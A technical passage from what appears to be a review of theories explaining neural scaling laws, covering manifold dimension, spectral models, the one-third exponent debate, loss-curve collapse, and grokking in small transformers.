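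The theory worked well when the experimenters controlled the data. They generated artificial data with random "teacher" networks that used between 2 and 19 input features, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The measured dimension d was close to 4/α, where α is the exponent of the students' loss. When the loss used the error to the power p instead of squaring it, α changed to about 2p/d, as the theory predicts.

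The theory also made a less obvious prediction about a teacher that adds the outputs of two separate functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The combined data have about nine dimensions, but a student can learn the two functions in separate parts of the network, so the six-input function alone should set the exponent. The experiment confirmed this. The result also shows why 4/d is, strictly speaking, a lower limit on the exponent, since a network can improve faster if it finds a simple structure in the data.

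The evidence from real data was weaker. For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 4/α matched the measured dimension well, but the models were overfitting, which violates an assumption of the theory. On three other image sets, the power laws themselves were less clear.

For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. A dimension of 90 requires an exponent of at least 0.044, so Kaplan's exponent satisfies the lower limit, but nearly any plausible measurement would have done so. Sharma and Kaplan said that finding equality would have been more exciting. When they used tokens from a single passage instead of many different texts, the dimension was about 7, and they concluded that one number may not describe the data manifold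 of language.

The theory also describes the loss above its floor, so Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 is a fairer comparison than Kaplan's. That exponent implies a dimension of about 12, which is even further from 90.

### Four regimes

If a small model trains on more and more data, its loss levels off at the best that a model of its size can do. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, worked out how quickly this happens in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). A random sample of D examples differs slightly from the full data, so the trained network differs from its infinite-data version by a random amount with variance proportional to 1/D. Errors in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving an excess test loss that is proportional to the variance and so also falls as 1/D. A similar argument applies to a very wide network trained on a small data set, except that the randomness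 comes from the starting weights and the variance is proportional to one over the width. Bahri and colleagues call both cases variance-limited.

In the other two cases, one resource is so plentiful that only the other limits the loss, which then depends on how finely the model can resolve the data manifold. With D training points on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest training point shrinks as D^(−1/d). This distance replaces the side s in the earlier argument, so the expected exponent is again about 4/d.

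| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width | A small data set | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |
| Parameters | A very large data set | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |

In the variance-limited rows, the exponent describes the loss above the plateau.

The variance-limited prediction is the clearest success in this literature. It has no fitted constants and assumes almost nothing about the data except that the loss responds smoothly. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to the predicted value of 1 in every combination of data set, architecture and loss function they tested. But to reach this regime they used models with about 1,000 parameters, or data sets of about 100 examples. Practical training is closer to the resolution-limited regime.

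This division helps explain why the exponents of the early 1990s did not fit practical training, since the inverse law for smooth networks applies in the regime where examples far outnumber parameters. By the same reasoning, Baidu's fixed-size translation models should eventually approach their plateaus with an exponent of 1, but the measured values were well below that, perhaps because the experiments never had enough data per parameter.

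The resolution-limited prediction is less well supported. Bahri and colleagues proved only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), and argued that the exponent is typically 4/d. Their teacher–student experiments matched 4/d, but for networks trained on standard image sets they described the relationship as "less clear". Other experiments supported the general idea that the data exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. Merging the 100 categories of an image set into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably.

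### Power law in, power law out

Another group of theories starts from the spectrum of the data, which is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much the data vary along one of a set of independent directions. For images and text, the eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, often fall roughly as a power of the rank.

Suppose the eigenvalue at rank i is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and a model has captured the first n directions. The variation it misses is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to n^(−a). With a = 0.3, capturing ten times as many directions halves the loss. The exponent is the same whether parameters or examples limit n.

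Bahri and colleagues derived this result for linear models with the replica method. They also connected it to the manifold account through Hermann Weyl's theorem that a function's spectrum must fall faster the smoother the function is and the fewer dimensions it has. In their experiments with random networks on handwritten digits, the measured exponent of the spectrum matched those of the loss. The theory did predict an exponent here, but for a simplified kind of network.

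In this simplified kind of model, called a random-feature model, the early layers keep their random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved such a model for any ratio of parameters to examples. They generated artificial data with a power-law spectrum from a hidden, or latent, space with M dimensions. The loss falls as a power law in one resource until the other becomes the bottleneck, much as Kaplan and colleagues observed in language models.

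In the solution, the power law appears only if the data vary more in some directions than in others. A linear model on the raw inputs is not enough, because an image with 3,072 pixel values offers only 3,072 directions, however many parameters we add. Nonlinear features continue the spectrum beyond the number of inputs.

The power law breaks down when either the number of features or the number of examples exceeds M. Maloney and colleagues noted that experiments on language models had not yet shown this breakdown. The prediction is definite, but nobody knows M for text, so a model that keeps improving never contradicts it.

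This theory takes the spectrum and its exponent as inputs. Maloney and colleagues report good agreement with simulations, which confirms the mathematics but not the description of language. The solution also assumes that training has fully converged, so it does not cover scaling with compute. It implies that parameters and examples should grow in equal proportion, as DeepMind had found a few months earlier, but Maloney and colleagues caution that this may not hold for networks that learn their own features.

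Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, have since made one step of the argument more precise. They passed normally distributed data with a power-law spectrum through random weights and a polynomial activation function, and showed that the features have the same exponent as the data, apart from a logarithmic correction. In this setting, the features' exponent therefore depends on an assumption about the data.

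### Common and rare patterns

Text consists of discrete words, so it may not resemble a smooth surface. Like the better-known quanta model, *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead treats learning as the collection of separate patterns. It assumes that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), as word frequencies are under Zipf's law, and that a model learns common patterns first. At any stage of training, the model has then learned nearly all the patterns more common than some rank k, called the frontier, and almost none of the rarer ones. The avoidable loss is the total frequency of the unlearned patterns, which is proportional to k^(−(a−1)).

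The exponents follow from how fast the frontier advances as each resource grows. Among D examples, the pattern at rank k appears about D·k^(−a) times, so the frontier is near rank D^(1/a) and the loss falls as D^(−(a−1)/a). If a pattern must appear ten times to be learned instead of once, only the coefficient changes. For model size, Zou and colleagues assume that the frontier grows as N^g, with g between 0 and 1, which makes the exponent g(a − 1).

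The theory has two free numbers, a and g, to match two exponents, so matching them tests it very little. Hoffmann's original exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, require a = 1.39 and g = 0.87. The corrected fit, with 0.35 and 0.37, requires a = 1.59 and g = 0.60. The theory allows both pairs, so it is equally compatible with the faulty fit and the corrected one.

Zou and colleagues also derive both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's conflicting advice on dividing a compute budget, by assuming that the two groups faced different bottlenecks. But the groups disagreed mostly because they counted parameters differently and used different training settings, so a theory in which both answers are correct probably explains an artefact.

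### From correlations in text to an exponent

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated a language model's data exponent from two measured properties of its training text. They describe their theory as the first to predict such an exponent quantitatively. It applies when the model is large and well trained enough that only the number of training tokens, D, limits the loss.

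The first property is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. For each pair of tokens, take the frequency with which one appears exactly n places after the other, and subtract the frequency expected if they were independent. This gives a large table of correlations for each distance n. Its overall strength (technically, its largest singular value) falls approximately as

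correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β).

This β has nothing to do with the β in Hoffmann's formula.

A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D, so a correlation is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√D. Solving for n gives the longest useful distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the prediction horizon:

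n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

With β = 0.88, ten times more data makes the horizon about 3.7 times longer.

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Let H(n) be the average uncertainty about the next token for a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens, measured in the same units as the loss. It falls towards a limit H(∞), which is the loss floor, and the theory assumes that it does so as

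H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ).

If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon and gains nothing from tokens beyond it, its loss is about H(n*). Substituting the horizon into the formula for uncertainty gives

L − H(∞) ∝ (D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is large if context is very informative (large γ) or if distant correlations are still strong enough to detect (small β).

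The weakest step is the assumption that the model makes good use of everything within its horizon. A model may be able to detect a correlation long before it learns to use it well. If the resulting excess loss falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), and the theory has no formula for δ. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the loss at each context length up to 12 tokens. Once there was ample data for a given length, the loss at that length approached its limit faster than D^(−γ/(2β)), as the assumption requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models with fixed features, including the random-feature models above.

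### Testing the prediction

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes and checked that larger models did not achieve a lower loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
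| γ, from uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

Each point is the lowest loss reached with a given amount of data, and the measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. For WikiText, the measured and predicted ranges overlap throughout. For TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger data sets. Once the fit includes nine or more points, the central prediction of 0.185 lies outside the measured interval, although the measured and predicted ranges still overlap. Some downward drift is expected, because the theory stops applying when the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read. A loss floor would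 have a similar effect.

Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust β or γ to fit the slope of the loss, and the agreement is much closer than the manifold account's was for language. They also tested the theory with a method familiar from finite-size scaling. They plotted the loss against the amount of data separately for each context length n, multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β). If the theory is right, the rescaled curves should fall onto one another, and for most models they did so quite well. The exception was a Llama-style transformer on TinyStories, whose curves aligned best with β near 0.65. That value would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

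Of the two inputs, β can be calculated without a model, by counting tokens. But there are far too many possible contexts to count for γ, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from trained language models, using the loss at each context length as an upper limit on the true uncertainty. They took the value from the model trained on the most data. For WikiText, the central estimate uses only the first three context lengths, because the loss at longer ones had not clearly settled.

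This is not circular, because γ describes how one model's loss varies with context, and the predicted exponent describes how the loss varies with data across many models. Different architectures, including a model that looks up phrases in the text instead of training a network, also gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. An earlier estimate of γ from compression programs was lower, at 0.23. With WikiText's β, it would predict an exponent of 0.122, below all the measured intervals, but that estimate came from other texts and counted characters instead of tokens.

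On both data sets, a straight line fitted to the first five losses still gives a narrower range for the exponent than the theory does, and it requires no measurements of the text. The theory also needs a well-trained model to estimate γ, so it doesn't yet remove the need to train one. But it offers a reason for the slope and some idea of when the slope should change. In WikiText, for example, correlations decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If γ stays the same, the loss curve should bend once there is enough data to extend the horizon past that distance.

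Even with the largest data sets in these experiments, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of 100,000 or more. At the rate measured for TinyStories, 10,000 times more data would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 5,600, but nobody has checked whether β and γ keep their values over such distances. The horizon is also not a hard limit on learning, because convolutional networks can learn artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure from less data than the detection argument implies.

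### Power laws without power-law data

In the spectral theories, the pattern-counting theories and the derivation from text, the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) challenge this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They found that the loss follows a power law even on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs, according to Cagnetta and colleagues' summary. A graph here is a set of points joined by lines. A walker moves along the lines at random, and the model has to predict the next point.

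In a simple random walk, the next step depends only on the current position, so context beyond one token doesn't help predict it. A growing horizon therefore cannot explain why the loss keeps falling. In Cagnetta's theory, all the improvement must then come from better use of the existing context, and the theory doesn't predict the exponent δ that describes this improvement.

The result does not refute the calculation for TinyStories and WikiText, where longer contexts clearly help. But it means that a power law in the loss is poor evidence for a power law in the data, because other mechanisms can also produce it. Some theorists derive power laws from how networks represent features, without any power law in the data.

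Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They consider the work of Cagnetta and colleagues progress, but judge that no theory can yet reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings. They also think the exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimiser. If so, a formula based only on the statistics of the text can be correct for some networks but not all.

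## Are the exponents the same across data and architectures?

Researchers use the word "universality" for three different claims about neural scaling. The weakest is that power laws appear throughout deep learning, whatever their exponents. The middle claim is that many architectures trained on the same data share an exponent, and that the data determine its value. Liu and Gore (2026) make the strongest claim in *Neural Scaling Universality*, that today's language models all have the same exponents, whatever text they are trained on, and that only the coefficients vary. Universality in physics means shared exponents, which the weakest claim does not require.

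### Heavy tails in the weights

Much of the evidence for the weak claim comes from inside trained networks. The weights of one layer form a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions in its input. If the weights were independent and normally distributed, the singular values would stay within a narrow range. Training makes some of them far larger, and the number above a given size falls roughly as a power law, a pattern called a heavy tail. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) proposes a model of this pattern. The individual weights have no heavy tail, so the heavy tail in the singular values must come from correlations between the weights.

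In the model, heavy tails have three independent causes: correlations in the data, less noise during training, and less randomness in the directions of the matrix's eigenvectors. An adjustable parameter sets how heavy the tail is, so the model allows many exponents. Hodgkinson and colleagues also argue that the data alone do not produce the tail, because measurements show that different architectures trained on the same data set do not have similar power laws.

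Researchers also use these tails to judge a model's quality without test data, which works only because the tails differ between models. A power law with an exponential cut-off can describe the weights better than a pure power law. The loss could still have a shared exponent, because networks with different weight spectra could improve at the same rate.

### Same data, different networks

The middle claim fits the language theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, whose formula depends only on two properties of the text. They suggest that architectures which quickly learn to use the context within their reach form a universality class. Architectures in this class would have the same exponent on a given text but different coefficients, and the exponent would change with the text. They exclude shallow networks and kernel methods, which use fixed features, and leave open whether convolutional networks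 and state-space models belong to the class.

Their direct evidence covers only similar architectures. On TinyStories, GPT-2-style transformers with two different ways of encoding a token's position, and a Llama-style transformer, all had loss curves compatible with the predicted data exponent of 0.185. They also trained Mamba, a state-space model without attention, but used it to check how uncertainty falls with context, not to measure the data exponent.

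The measured exponent changed with the text. The intervals for TinyStories and WikiText never overlap when both are fitted to the same number of points. Bahri's experiments with added noise showed a similar effect for images.

The optimiser seems to affect mainly the coefficient. Liu and Gore cite *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), in which the newer optimiser Muon was faster than the standard Adam by a roughly constant factor, with a similar exponent. A constant speed-up shifts the loss curve sideways on logarithmic axes without changing its slope.

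These results favour the middle claim, but only over short ranges of data and a few architectures. The fitted slopes also depend on how researchers treat the loss floor, so two texts with different floors could appear to have different exponents.

### A renormalization group for networks

Applying the renormalization group to networks requires a notion of scale, which Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) take from the spectrum in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They start with an infinitely wide network trained with squared error. Its output is a sum of independent patterns, or modes, ranked by how easily the network learns them. They assume that ease of learning falls with rank k as k^(−(1+a)), and that each mode's contribution to the correct answer falls as k^(−(1+b)).

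With P examples, the network learns the modes up to a rank proportional to P^(1/(1+a)) and few beyond it. Unless b is very large, the loss from the modes it misses is proportional to

P^(−b/(1+a)).

Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the modes that are hardest to learn and stretch the ranks of the remaining modes over the original range. This replaces the step of grouping a magnet's units into blocks.

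The paper then adds a small term that stands for the effects of finite width or of a different loss function. For positive b, the term's influence fades as the amount of data grows, and the network behaves more and more like the infinitely wide one. Physicists would recognise this as universality, since many different corrections lead to the same final behaviour. They normally describe how fast a correction grows or fades by a single number, its scaling dimension. That number is ill-defined here because the modes are discrete and all of them interact, so the paper replaces it with a "scaling interval".

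The theory does not fix the exponent, because both a and b are inputs, and a depends on the architecture as well as the data. The derivation also assumes nearly infinite width, weak nonlinearity, power-law data and training that settles into a statistical equilibrium. A language model with limited width and a strongly nonlinear output is far from that setting.

### Why training time might give one third

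For Liu and Gore, the strong nonlinearity is what fixes the exponent. They write the loss as

L = A/τ^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + L₀.

Here m is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ is the loss floor. The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a step with a small learning rate adds less to it. If training uses each token once, at a constant learning rate and batch size, τ is proportional to the number of tokens D, and the first term also falls as D^(−1/3).

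The exponent of one third comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to the exponential of each score. The same formula gives the probabilities of a magnet's states, with higher scores corresponding to lower energies. Multiplying all the scores by a larger number β concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, just as cooling the magnet concentrates it on the lowest-energy states. Text often has one very likely next token, so a model has to learn large differences between scores.

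Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only β still has to grow. Liu and colleagues calculate the remaining loss with a low-temperature expansion, but counting near-ties gives the same answer. In most contexts the best token is far ahead and costs almost nothing. The loss comes from contexts in which the top two scores, before multiplication, are within about 1/β of each other. The share of such contexts is proportional to 1/β, so

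L ∝ 1/β.

Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 1/β². If β grows at the rate 1/β², then β³ grows in proportion to τ, and

L ∝ τ^(−1/3).

Halving this part of the loss requires doubling β, which takes eight times as long. The text affects the coefficient but not the exponent, as long as near-ties are neither unusually rare nor unusually common.

The argument applies only when β is large enough for the predictions to be peaked but still well below its final value. Liu and colleagues estimate that predictions become peaked at a β of about 4.6 and that text requires a β of at least 6.9. If these estimates are accurate, the argument applies only over a narrow range of β. But both rely on the assumption that the scores are independent and normally distributed, which may not be true in a real model.

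In experiments with a one-layer network, the loss followed the one-third law when the target probabilities were sharply peaked and fell much faster when they were flat. Adding layers, using data with a power-law structure, or switching to handwritten digits did not change the exponent. With weight decay, β stopped growing, yet the loss still fell with an exponent of one third. Liu and colleagues think the weights were rotating towards the right directions, which their derivation does not cover. The same thing happened late in the training of Pythia, a set of eight openly published language models, so the measurements from that stage support the exponent better than the mechanism proposed to explain it.

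### Width and depth

A language model represents each token with at most several thousand numbers, but it has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens and perhaps many more concepts. It can give each one a direction in the space of those numbers. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so some must overlap, which is called superposition. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Vectors spread out as evenly as possible also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. If the error comes from these overlaps, the loss is proportional to 1/m.

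Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* with a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then restores it. They adjusted the weight decay to make the network keep either only the most common features or all of them. When it kept only the most common ones, the exponent depended on the data. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature was proportional to k^(−s), the exponent was about s − 1, as in the pattern-counting theories. When the network kept all the features, the exponent was close to 1 whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

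Even then, the exponent depended on the data when s was above about 1.5, rising to roughly 2(s − 1). Token frequencies in text have s close to 1, so language should be in the range where the exponent does not depend on s. In four families of published language models, the squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. However, these models get deeper as they get wider, so a fit to width alone includes some of the effect of depth. An exponent of 1 for width could also come from the random starting weights in Bahri's variance-limited regime, although that regime applies to small data sets.

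The depth term comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which found that most layers make similar small corrections to the same representation. If their errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers divides the squared error by ℓ. If the layers instead approximated a smooth transformation in ever finer steps, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³, which does not match the measurements. The paper rejects the idea that each added layer handles a further level of abstraction, though groups of layers may have different functions. It notes that other mechanisms could also produce the 1/ℓ law.

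It also doesn't explain why the layers behave alike. The follow-up *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) takes up that question and points out that the depth exponent depends on the spectrum of the data in simplified models with linear attention. The strong claim therefore holds only if the nonlinear attention in real transformers removes that dependence.

### How well the fixed exponents fit

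The three terms together give the familiar laws for model size and compute. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion. Both then grow as N^(1/3), and the loss they contribute together falls as N^(−1/3). Parameters and data therefore have the same exponent, so the best use of extra compute is to increase both in the same proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The loss above the floor then falls as compute to the power −1/6, so halving that part of the loss takes 64 times as much compute.

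At the optimum, the contributions of limited data, width and depth to the loss are in the ratio 3:2:1. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, a model with 62 layers and a width of 4,000 has about 12 billion parameters and should train on about 430 billion tokens. Limited data then add 0.143 to the loss, limited width 0.095 and limited depth 0.048, on top of a floor of 1.785.

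Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, but they also report fits with free exponents. Besides Pythia and Chinchilla, they used Farseer, a family of models that another group trained to study scaling.

| | Prediction | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for time or data | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
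| Exponent for width | 1 | not given | 0.87 ± 0.06 | cannot be separated |
| Exponent for depth | 1 | not given | 0.97 ± 0.20 | cannot be separated |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.333 | not given | not given | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Data coefficient | none | 2,178 ± 421 | 1,084 ± 11 | 918 ± 6 |

The Pythia figures for time come from four of the eight models. Farseer's width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects.

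The data exponents agree well with one third, given that three groups trained these models on different text. The other exponents agree less well. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction, and Farseer's parameter exponent about three. Liu and Gore call the values "broadly consistent" with theirs. That is reasonable for an approximate law, but the values are weaker support for exponents that are supposed to be exact.

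The choice of runs also matters. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data (out of 245) and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss (out of 404), arguing that these models had not trained long enough for the law to apply. They chose each cut-off to make the fitted coefficients as precise as possible with the exponents held fixed, and this tends to favour runs that follow the formula. For Pythia, they fitted the width and depth terms and the floor to only six models, and they say this evidence is less conclusive.

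Most of the exponents were also known beforehand, since the corrected Chinchilla fit of 2024 had values close to one third. Liu and colleagues see signs of the one-third law as early as 2017, in two fixed-size translation models from a Baidu survey. But the same survey found much smaller exponents for translation models that could grow with the data and for models that predict the next word.

The derivation fixes the exponent at one third, so these data could have contradicted it. But Liu and Gore fitted all the retained runs at once, so their fits do not show whether fixing the exponents predicts larger models better than leaving them free. Their formula, like Hoffmann's, adds separate terms for data and model size. Formulas that let the two interact have predicted some held-out runs better, though Liu and Gore expect such interactions to become negligible in large, well-trained models.

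They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification, and expect other universality classes to exist. If it is right, developers should study the coefficients, which determine the best shape of a model and the best amount of data. These are hard to estimate precisely, though. The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of the ratio between two coefficients, so a 10% error in the ratio changes that number by about a third. Liu and Gore's fit with separate width and depth terms gives 36 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, while the coefficients from their simpler fit to the same runs imply about 24.

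### Loss curves that collapse

Researchers can also compare whole loss curves instead of fitted exponents. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes, each for the compute-optimal length of time. When they rescaled every curve so that compute and loss both equal 1 at the end of training, the curves nearly coincided. If the learning rate decreased during training, the rescaled curves differed from one another by less than the curves of a single model trained repeatedly with different random seeds. They call this supercollapse and observed it with several data sets, architectures and learning rate schedules.

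This precision says little about whether the exponents are universal. Suppose the loss above the floor is the sum of a parameter term with exponent p and a data term with exponent q. At the compute-optimal point, the two terms have a fixed ratio for every model size. After a fraction x of the training, the loss above the floor, divided by its final value, is then

(q + p·x^(−q)) / (p + q).

Model size has dropped out, so the curves collapse onto one another for any values of p and q. If both are one third, a model of any size that has used a tenth of its data has 1.58 times its final avoidable loss. Other exponents would give a different shared curve. Actual curves also depend on the learning rate schedule, which Qiu and colleagues account for with a simple model of training noise.

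Collapse is therefore a sensitive test of whether models of different sizes follow the same formula. Collapse does not occur when the settings are badly adjusted for model size, so the test is useful to engineers who carry settings over from small models to large ones.

### One third or 0.14 to 0.19?

The strong claim conflicts most directly with the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText. Part of the gap may come from the loss floor. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted floor, while Cagnetta and colleagues measured the slope of the total loss, which equals the true exponent times the share of the loss above the floor. An exponent of one third would be measured as 0.185 if the floor made up about 45% of the loss, and as 0.141 if it made up about 58%, neither of which is implausible.

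Liu and colleagues explain Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 in the same way, since Kaplan's formula has no floor. But a floor would also bend the line on a log-log plot. With a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of one third, the slope would fall from about 0.19 at the highest loss that Kaplan's formula gives for his data sets to about 0.06 at the lowest. Kaplan and colleagues reported a straight line, apart from a poor fit on the smallest data sets.

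The small corpora give mixed evidence of such a bend. If a floor caused TinyStories' initial slope of 0.185, ten times more data should reduce the slope to about 0.12. The fitted slope falls only from about 0.19 to 0.16. For WikiText, the slope rises slightly, which a floor cannot explain.

Subtracting a floor would also change the prediction, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ, the exponent for how uncertainty falls with context, without subtracting one. A corrected γ would be larger. For the predicted exponent to reach one third, γ would have to be about 0.59 for TinyStories and 0.63 for WikiText, instead of 0.325 and 0.265. A moderate correction could raise both the predicted and measured exponents and leave them in agreement below one third.

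The training regimes also differ. Cagnetta and colleagues tuned each model to reach the lowest possible loss on its sample, so the amount of text limited how far the loss could fall. In Liu and Gore's account, the number of training steps is the limit, and developers might lower the loss further by reusing old text.

This difference cannot reconcile the two exponents as D grows without limit. A single pass is one way to train on a sample, so its loss cannot be lower than the best loss achievable from that sample. If the best achievable loss approaches the floor as D^(−0.185), a single-pass loss that kept approaching the same floor as D^(−1/3) would eventually fall below the best achievable loss. At least one of the laws must therefore stop holding, or the fitted floors must be wrong.

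Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller exponents belong to an early stage, when predictions are still fairly flat and the statistics of the text matter more, and that the exponent becomes one third as predictions sharpen. The language theory allows a similar change, because the remaining loss may fall faster once the useful context reaches the model's limit.

An experiment could separate these explanations if the floor were known rather than fitted. Artificial languages make this possible because their unpredictability can be calculated, and researchers have already built some in which γ and β can be set independently. Experimenters could use two languages with predicted exponents of 0.15 and 0.25, both with next-token probabilities peaked enough for the softmax argument to apply. They would train at least two architectures on each language, both in a single pass and with repeated passes,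 using models large enough that their size does not limit performance. They would also record how sharp the predictions become, and hold back the largest runs to test whether the theories predict them better than a line fitted to the smaller runs.

If the exponent is fixed at one third, a thousandfold increase in data should reduce the loss above the floor tenfold in both languages. If the data determine the exponent, that loss should fall about 2.8-fold in one language and 5.6-fold in the other, for every architecture in the class. If the exponents start at the lower values implied by those smaller reductions and rise to one third as the predictions sharpen, Liu and Gore's two-stage account would be right.

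## Are abrupt changes during training, such as grokking, phase transitions?

Some networks do badly on unseen examples for most of their training and then become nearly perfect comparatively quickly. Researchers often call such changes phase transitions. The most careful test so far supports that name for one small task, but the test covers a narrow range of sizes, and what an infinitely large version of the system would be is unclear.

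### From memorising to generalising

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables of modular arithmetic, in which counting restarts at a fixed number, as on a clock. If it restarts at 97, then 90 + 10 = 3, and the addition table has 97², or 9,409, entries. The network trained on a random part of the table and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

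In their best-known run, a network with about 400,000 parameters trained on half of a division table. It got nearly all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it was still hardly better than guessing on the unseen entries, but by about a million it was close to perfect. The published plot makes this rise look steeper than it was because the time axis is logarithmic. The interval from 100,000 to a million steps is nine tenths of the run, but it takes up the same width on the plot as the interval from 10,000 to 100,000.

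The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In a table that combines permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries used for training, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% makes it about five to eight times longer. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes to the training method, but it is not essential, since the best-known run used none.

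### What happens during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. The network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. For modulus p and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using

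cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

with a similar identity for the sine. It can then score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the rotation takes care of restarting the count at p. One value of k is not enough in practice. With p = 97 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

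Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could use what they call progress measures to track how much of it was present at any point in training. The network first memorises the training examples. The rotation circuit then grows gradually, but test accuracy stays low because the memorised part still interferes with the answers to unseen questions. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the network loses its memorising components. Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking is a gradual process rather than a sudden shift.

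This is good evidence that the network does not discover the rule in a single moment. It does not rule out a phase transition, because every finite system changes smoothly, including a magnet. We can infer little about the limit of infinite size from a network of one size, whether we look at a smooth internal measure or a steep accuracy curve.

Researchers also usually derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks. This does not settle whether such measures can give warning of a jump.

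### Secret bits and repeated words

A parity task shows why visible progress can come so late. The input is a string of random bits, and the task is to say whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd. If three of 50 positions are secret, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Knowing two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Accuracy therefore stays at 50% until the network uses all three.

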